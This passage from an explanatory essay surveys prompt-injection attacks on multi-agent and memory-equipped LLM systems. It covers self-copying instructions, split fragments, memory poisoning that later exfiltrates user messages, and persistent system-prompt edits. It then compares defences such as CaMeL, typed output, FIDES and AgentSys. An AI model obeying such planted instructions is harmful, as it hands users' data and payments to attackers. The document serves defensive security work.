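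Once outside text is mixed with the rest of the prompt, it is hard to tell why an agent proposes an action. An assistant that proposes to edit a supplier's record may be following the user's request or an attacker's. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the step with instructions removed from the outside text and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. None of the *AgentDojo* attacks tested succeeded against this defence, and it raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of harmless cases. But the defence works only if outside text is identified as such, so the digest would need a label too.

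### Instructions that copy themselves

A plain command tends to get lost as it passes through several agents, since any of them may leave it out. To prevent this, Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, planted text that instructed agents to copy all of it into their next message. The text also told an agent to drop its task, gave each agent in the system a job, and reserved a space for collecting data. The last agent did not copy the text, so that the user would see only the result, such as a malicious link.

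One study tested chains in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and others worked as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. It compared self-copying text with a simpler version that told the first agent to say "perform A", which the second agent would then receive as an instruction. When each agent could see only part of the earlier messages, the simpler version had trouble getting past the second agent, and only the self-copying text kept spreading. The self-copying text still succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent could see the whole history. Triedman and colleagues summarise the study's results as a success rate of more than 80% with GPT-4o.

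The attack needs every agent in such a chain to obey, so one agent that writes an honest summary can stop it. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are well out of date. The more recent *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents. Attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design reduced this to 4.2%.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town whose inhabitants were agents that talked in random pairs and remembered the conversations. The text spread from one infected agent to all ten agents in a small town within five turns, and to all 50 in a larger one in about 11. This happened only when the text also manipulated the scores that decided which memories an agent looked up; otherwise, the infection soon died out.

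### Instructions in pieces

An attacker can also avoid writing a complete command. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split an instruction into two fragments with the same label. One might mention sending the contents of a confidential report, and the other might mention an outside recipient. A third piece of text tells the agent to find the labelled passages, combine them and follow the result, without naming the action or the target. The researchers placed the fragments in thousands of tokens of filler. A program then tried each version on the target agent and revised it, using at most 129 runs per attack.

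The tests covered seven models on simulated email, GitHub and Slack tasks. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for complete instructions refined in the same way. Unrefined fragments succeeded only 5.1% of the time.

On four of the models, the fragments never succeeded without filler but succeeded 75.3% of the time with 8,000 tokens of it. This is encouraging for the reader-agent arrangement, because a summary removes filler. However, the tests did not include a summariser between the text and the agent, and a reader agent might combine the fragments itself and write the complete instruction into its digest.

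The fragments can also arrive in separate tool outputs. Lee and colleagues tested this, repeating each fragment three times and adding an early hint to keep related information in mind. The attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time on average with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all of these attacks, while Ministral-3-14B carried out 96.3% of them with the longer filler.

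If a developer has each of the clerk's emails summarised in a separate model call, an attacker could split an instruction across two emails. A detector that checks one email at a time would find no complete command in either, and the two halves would first appear together when a model combines the summaries.

### Text that stays in memory

Many assistants save notes, such as the user's preferences and recent projects, and add them to prompts in later sessions. If an attacker's text gets into these notes, it can reappear after the session in which the agent read it.

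Ordinary companies already try this. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports on an investigation by Microsoft's security researchers. A website offers a button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance and healthcare. Free software for making the buttons is promoted as a way to build "presence in AI memory".

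Markers around outside content don't help here, because the text arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft counted attempts, and The Decoder notes that their success varies between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. If an attempt succeeded, a digest agent with the same memory might include that company's announcements in every later digest. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete anything suspicious.

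The agent's summary can also put an attacker's text into memory. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed that a session summary could plant instructions in the memory of an agent built on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) cites this work as confirmation that an injection can cause lasting malicious behaviour, and measures a similar attack in detail.

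Researchers built a simulated email assistant with a memory. The attacker sends one email, and when the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the hidden instructions go into memory. They have no effect until the user mentions taxes, health, finances, legal matters or identity documents in a later session, when the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. A program refined each attack email over as many as 40 rounds. With 100 harmless sessions between the planting of the instructions and the user's message, the attack still succeeded up to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. Four defences reduced the rate to between 0% and 5% in most setups, but some stopped the assistant from doing useful tasks.

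This attack needs a memory, a tool that reads outside content and a tool that sends data. A digest agent with a memory has only the first two, so it could not send the email itself. But if the user's other sessions use the same memory, the agent can store the attacker's text there, and an assistant that can send email may act on it in a later session. This could happen even if each session satisfies Meta's Rule of Two on its own.

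Memory also gives one email many chances to work. If a stored instruction has a 1% chance of taking effect each time the agent runs, and the runs are independent, it has a 92% chance of taking effect at least once in 250 daily runs. Deleting the original email doesn't remove the stored instruction. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warns that an attacker could also plant harmless-looking fragments in memory at different times, which later form a working instruction.

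When an agent has more tools, an attacker can even add to the operator's instructions. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a demonstration in which the security firm HiddenLayer used a web page to make OpenClaw run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the text that sets its rules at the start of each session. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server. This version of the attack would not have worked on an agent with no tool for running code.

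A digest agent that writes its own memory is no longer strictly read-only, since it can change the text that guides its later runs. The developer can let only the user edit the saved preferences, and can have ordinary code record which emails the agent has already covered. A list of message numbers is enough to prevent repeated items without storing any text written by outsiders.

Some digest agents have a memory that nobody planned. If the agent reads yesterday's digest to report what has changed, any line that an attacker got into it is also in today's prompt. The same happens if the digest is emailed to a folder that the agent reads, where it also comes from a familiar sender. The code that fetches the clerk's emails should therefore skip any that the agent sent.

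## Limiting what a reader agent can pass on

If the payments assistant reads a plain-text digest, a sentence from the attacker's email can reach it. The developer can make this harder by limiting how much of the reader agent's output the main agent reads. The strictest designs let the main agent read none of it, while the loosest let it read short pieces of text in fields that it named beforehand.

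Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: untrusted content that an agent has taken in must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns restrict an agent to certain kinds of task. The patterns also assume that an attacker may hijack the model that reads the content.

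### A summary the main agent never reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models with an ordinary program, the controller, between them. One model has the tools and reads only trusted text, mainly the user's requests. The other reads untrusted content and has no tools. They correspond to the main agent and the reader agent. If the clerk asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

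1. The main agent tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The main agent asks for a summary of VAR1 without seeing what VAR1 contains.
3. The controller gives the email to the reader agent and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The main agent tells the controller to display VAR2 after a short introduction.
5. The controller inserts the text of the summary and shows it to the clerk.

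An attacker who hijacks the reader agent can choose every word of the summary, but the main agent receives only the variable name "VAR2". The email therefore can't change which tools the main agent calls, no matter how vulnerable either model is to prompt injection.

This protection also prevents the main agent from making any decision that depends on the email's content. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the main agent would undo the protection.

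Another flaw in the pattern is that a hidden value can still do harm when a tool uses it. Suppose the clerk asks the payments assistant to pay the latest invoice from Northfield Supplies. The main agent has the reader agent extract the account number, stores it as VAR3, and calls the payment tool with VAR3. If the latest invoice is a forgery, VAR3 contains the attacker's account number, so the money goes to the attacker even though the main agent chose the right tool.

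### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this flaw, as Willison acknowledges. The main agent reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and passes untrusted content to the reader agent.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks this information along with the tool and its arguments, then allows or denies the call. The company could set a policy that the payment tool accepts account numbers only from the company's own supplier records. The interpreter would then refuse to pay the account in VAR3, because that number came from an email. Somebody has to think of this rule in advance, though, and if the policy lets the amount come from the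 email, a forged invoice can still inflate it.

CaMeL's implementation also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that when a plan fails, the system retries outside the interpreter that checks the policies. The new attempt starts as if it had read nothing untrusted, even though it depends on error messages from the previous one. An attacker who can influence an error message might therefore influence the next plan. The paper also found that the interpreter sometimes tracked untrusted data in unexpected ways, and it offers a replacement with a formal proof of correctness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make a plan hard to analyse before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended CaMeL to systems of several agents and adapted *AgentDojo* to test them.

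Running the plan as a program also prevents a model from skipping or rearranging the plan's steps. Poehnelt's *Triaging Gmail with Claude Subagents* describes a system without this protection, in which a coordinating agent and five others sort an inbox. A program checks each agent's commands against that agent's own list, so the agent that applies labels, for example, can't open the body of an email. But the rule that every email must first pass a security check is only an instruction in a prompt, and the coordinating agent could fail to follow it.

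Planning everything in advance works badly for some tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives the example of software engineering, where an agent must see the result of each change before deciding on the next. A digest agent with fixed sources avoids this problem because it can follow the same steps every morning.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

Many main agents need to know something about the content. Willison allowed one exception to the unread variable. The main agent may see the reader agent's answer if ordinary code can confirm that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

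Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the same idea in their map-reduce pattern. The system gives each document to a separate copy of the reader agent, which returns a tightly limited answer, and a later step combines the answers. In their example, an agent must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. Each copy of the reader agent answers only whether its file contains an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by supplying a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect the answers about other files.

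The context-minimisation pattern guards against instructions planted in the user's own message. The software turns the message into a limited request, such as a database query, and removes the original before the model writes its answer. This doesn't help with the attacker's email, which the model still has to read. It could help with "Summarize with AI" buttons that put a company's instructions into the user's message. The software would reduce the message to a request to summarise the page, removing the instruction to remember the company.

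In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reader agent return a record, called typed output, instead of one answer. The record can contain whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has checked, but no free text. The reader agent can also store text in variables that the main agent can't read.

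One of the three agents built this way is a shopping agent, which has to judge products from reviews that anyone can write. The reader agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The main agent sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews. If a product has nine reviews, one false review can move each median no further than the next score above or below it. If a product has only one review, whoever wrote it determines both medians.

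A scheduling agent receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed list, while the description of the meeting stays in a variable the agent doesn't read. A software repair agent receives the type of bug and the numbers of the relevant files and lines, but never reads the bug report. A planner uses this information to write three possible repairs. A judge that has read the report then chooses one, but can return only its number.

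The clerk's reader agent could produce a record with three fields.

| Field | Permitted values | Record for the attacker's email |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Invoice, change of supplier details, question, other | Change of supplier details |
| Urgent | Yes or no | Yes |
| Date | Any day in the next 365 days | 12 October |

Ordinary code can add the email's number in the mailbox to the record so that the clerk can find the email. It should leave out the subject line and the sender's display name, because the attacker writes both. The record shows that someone wants to change a supplier's details, but it gives the payments assistant no account number, explanation or instruction. The assistant can put the email at the top of the clerk's task list, but it should do little more than that.

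The number of possible outputs limits how much information an attacker can pass on. The record has 4 × 2 × 365 = 2,920 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 2,920 ≈ 11.5 bits. A 600-character summary at 8 bits a character carries up to 4,800 bits, about 417 times as much.

| What the main agent reads from one source | Possible versions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a variable | 1 | 0 |
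| Whether a file contains an invoice | 2 | 1 |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| The clerk's record | 2,920 | 11.5 |
| A 600-character summary | 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ | 4,800 |

The figure for the summary is an upper limit because most strings of 600 characters are gibberish. However, 600 characters of ordinary English are enough for several complete instructions.

A record is only this small if the software limits every field. A whole number with 1,445 digits can encode as much as the 600-character summary. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent attackers from encoding text in them, and a developer should also cap the size of numbers. An attacker can also spread text across several emails. Forty records carry about 460 bits, enough for 57 characters, although the main agent would have to decode them and have no reason to try.

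The reader agent also has to process each email in a separate call. If one call produces all 40 records, the attacker's email can change the records for the other 39 emails.

### Trust and confidentiality labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks what the main agent has read and restricts its tools accordingly. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which shows whether it is trusted or could contain something from an attacker, and a confidentiality label, which either marks it as "public" or "secret" or lists the people who may read it.

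When a model writes something from several inputs, the software can't easily tell which of them affected the result. It therefore assumes that they all did. The result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔, called the join, takes the more restrictive value of each label. With lists of readers, only people on both lists may read the result.

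Suppose the reader agent writes a digest from one public web page and one private email from the clerk's manager, and the company treats internal email as trusted.

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web page | Untrusted | Public | Everyone |
| Manager's email | Trusted | Secret | Clerk and manager |
| Digest of both | Untrusted | Secret | Clerk and manager |

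The digest is more restricted than either source. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as editing a supplier's record, only if it made the decision in a trusted context. An agent in an untrusted context may still send data, but only to people allowed to read it. Once the payments assistant has read this digest, it can't edit a record without approval, and it can send the digest only to the clerk and the manager.

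Each added source can further limit who may read the digest. If the reader agent also includes an email that only the clerk and an auditor may read, only the clerk may read the whole digest. A digest of 45 sources will be untrusted and have very few permitted readers. Labelling each item separately solves this only if a separate model call writes each item.

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data in variables when reading it would restrict the main agent further. If the main agent needs something from a variable, it can query the reader agent for an answer in a fixed format. It can also open the variable and read everything, but the restrictions then apply. CaMeL doesn't have this last option, because its plan can't depend on what the tools return.

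Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same tool calls and final response solve it whatever the data contains. Producing a digest qualifies if the summary stays in a variable that the main agent doesn't read. The main agent fetches the emails, has the reader agent summarise them, and displays the result. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" doesn't qualify, because the agent has to know what the tasks are before it can choose its tools. The clerk's company's task stops being data-independent when the company lets the digest determine what the payments assistant does.

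### AgentSys: text in requested fields

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets text through, but only in fields that the main agent has requested. The main agent lists these fields, such as a name and an email address, before it sees a tool's output. A temporary reader agent fills them in, and the system then discards everything else that this agent read or wrote. If the reader agent tries to use a tool that could change something, another model first compares the request with the user's task, without seeing the untrusted content.

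Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a name field can contain "Alice" followed by an instruction. The final check on the record also seems loose, because they describe the main agent as accepting any object in valid JSON, a common format for structured data. That would allow an extra field, which one of their test attacks asked the reader agent to add. Ordinary code could reject fields that the main agent hadn't requested and limit the length of the others. With a 40-character limit, a name could carry at most 320 bits.

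### Security and lost usefulness in tests

Wen and colleagues compared several defences on *AgentDojo*, using GPT-4o-mini. Their results include Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys with isolated reader agents only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
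| Complete AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

In Wen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) instead describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all *AgentDojo* attacks with "comparable task performance". The choice of model may explain part of the difference, since CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any data. Wen and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system. But Kolluri and colleagues, whose system is more like CaMeL, also put the loss of completed tasks from such strict designs at up to 30% on *AgentDojo*. The loss is probably real, and its size depends on the model and the tasks.

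AgentSys completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which Wen and colleagues attribute to shorter prompts that keep the model focused. The difference is less than one percentage point, so it is safer to say only that AgentSys did not reduce task completion. However, it used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

AgentSys also did well when a program revised the attacks, which succeeded in only 2.1% of cases overall. In the banking tasks, which are the closest to the clerk's work, they succeeded in 6.9%, or about 10 of 144 cases. That rate would be worrying in an agent that can make payments. Attackers could also do better than this, because AgentSys makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

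FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES. The security therefore comes from the policies. The variables and fixed-format answers help the agent complete more tasks while the policies are enforced. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its added mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

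Typed output reduced the attack success rate to zero in all three of Jacob and colleagues' case studies, with what they call "strong, non-trivial utility". They used fixed injections, which are normally a weak test, but the wording matters little here because none of it reaches the main agent. The case studies are a better test of usefulness than of security. Even without a defence, the agent succeeded in only 21.8% of the shopping tasks.

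### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that counting completed tasks is the wrong way to measure the drawbacks of these designs. In practice, an agent without such a design often has to ask a person before every consequential action. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that received no approvals with an unprotected one that, in effect, received as many as it needed. A fairer comparison would also count the approvals each agent needs.

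Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. It gives the main agent the labels and policies, so that the main agent can account for them when planning instead of running into them. The table shows the *AgentDojo* results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed, any number of approvals | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
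| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one-seventh as many approvals as the basic agent and completed more tasks. With GPT-4o, however, it completed only 61.4% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent, though it still reduced approvals from 59.4 to 23.8. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how well the model can plan. Planning also made Prudentia more expensive: on office tasks with GPT-4o, it cost about 3.9 cents per task, compared with 1.0 cent for a basic agent with labels.

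These counts come from runs without attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every harmless request and stop every harmful one, which favours all the agents. Willison expected users to start clicking "OK" as fast as possible. If he is right, an agent that asks seven times is safer than one that asks 52 times, because the user is more likely to read the requests.

Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, supports a similar approach for the same reason. A program checks each action against fixed rules before the agent takes it, and asks the user only about riskier actions. In one of Google's examples, the program asks about purchases between $100 and $500 and blocks anything more expensive. In another, an agent that has just read data from a suspicious source can't send email outside the company unless the user approves.

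Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a source instead of approving each action. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out all ten. This saves nine approvals but makes a mistake more harmful. If the clerk vouches for the attacker's email without checking it, the payments assistant can treat everything in it as trusted.

Approvals are still needed to guard against the model's own errors. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the policies can't detect whether an agent has misunderstood the user.

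### False values, harmful options and drafts

Typed output guarantees the form of a value but not its truth. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading data from the attacks they aim to stop. In the clerk's example, the attacker can get the "urgent" flag by writing an urgent email and choose a date just before the next payment run. The reader agent would produce a valid record without being hijacked.

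A permitted value can also be harmful in itself, even if the reader has only a few to choose from. Suppose the developer adds a fifth category, "approved change of supplier details", and the payments assistant updates the supplier's record whenever it receives that category. An attacker can then redirect the supplier's payments by controlling one choice out of five, or about 2.3 bits. The developer should assume that the attacker will choose the worst value in every field, and should allow only values that would do little harm if they were false.

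Some tasks require the reader agent to pass on free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that answers emails with information from the user's inbox. The main agent can send the reader agent's draft without reading it, which protects the main agent but not the recipient. A hijacked reader agent could hide private data in the draft or include new injections aimed at a colleague's assistant. Planning the agent's actions in advance leaves a similar risk. If the user asks an agent to send today's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

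### Digests for people

A digest for the clerk is also free text. In Willison's example, the controller shows the user the whole summary, including anything the attacker put in it. Jacob and colleagues say that the user can safely read a summary produced this way. This is true in that no agent will act on it, but the clerk may. Willison describes a summary in which the attacker tells the user to paste a block of encoded text into a website to see a funny picture. The block contains the user's private data, so pasting it there sends the data to the attacker.

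Prudentia's policies let the agent show text to the user without approval, because they don't count displaying text as a consequential action. In a sample run, the user asks for a password reset link, and a search finds two emails, one from the service's support address and one from an AOL address. The agent opens the first, shows the user its link and finishes without asking for approval. That was the right email, but the policies would also have let the agent show a link from the other one.

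Labels still help keep a digest confidential, since the software can withhold it from anyone who isn't allowed to read all its sources. Kolluri and colleagues also suggest showing labels, which an attacker can't alter, in approval requests. A digest could print them beside each item's source.

The developer could go further and give the clerk typed records as well. Ordinary code would turn the attacker's email into the line "Change of supplier details, marked urgent, 12 October", with a link to the email. The attacker couldn't add a phone number or a reassuring explanation to this line. But 20 such lines would only sort the clerk's inbox, and the clerk would have to open the emails to learn what they said. Campbell's newsletter digest would lose even more, because it could keep its six categories but not the findings of a study or the line on why each item matters.

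A digest could use fixed lines for emails about payments and free text for everything else. The software should choose the format by folder, so that everything in the accounts inbox gets a fixed line and only the newsletter folder gets free text. If the reader agent decided which emails were about payments, a hijacked agent could classify the attacker's email as a newsletter and put any text in the digest.
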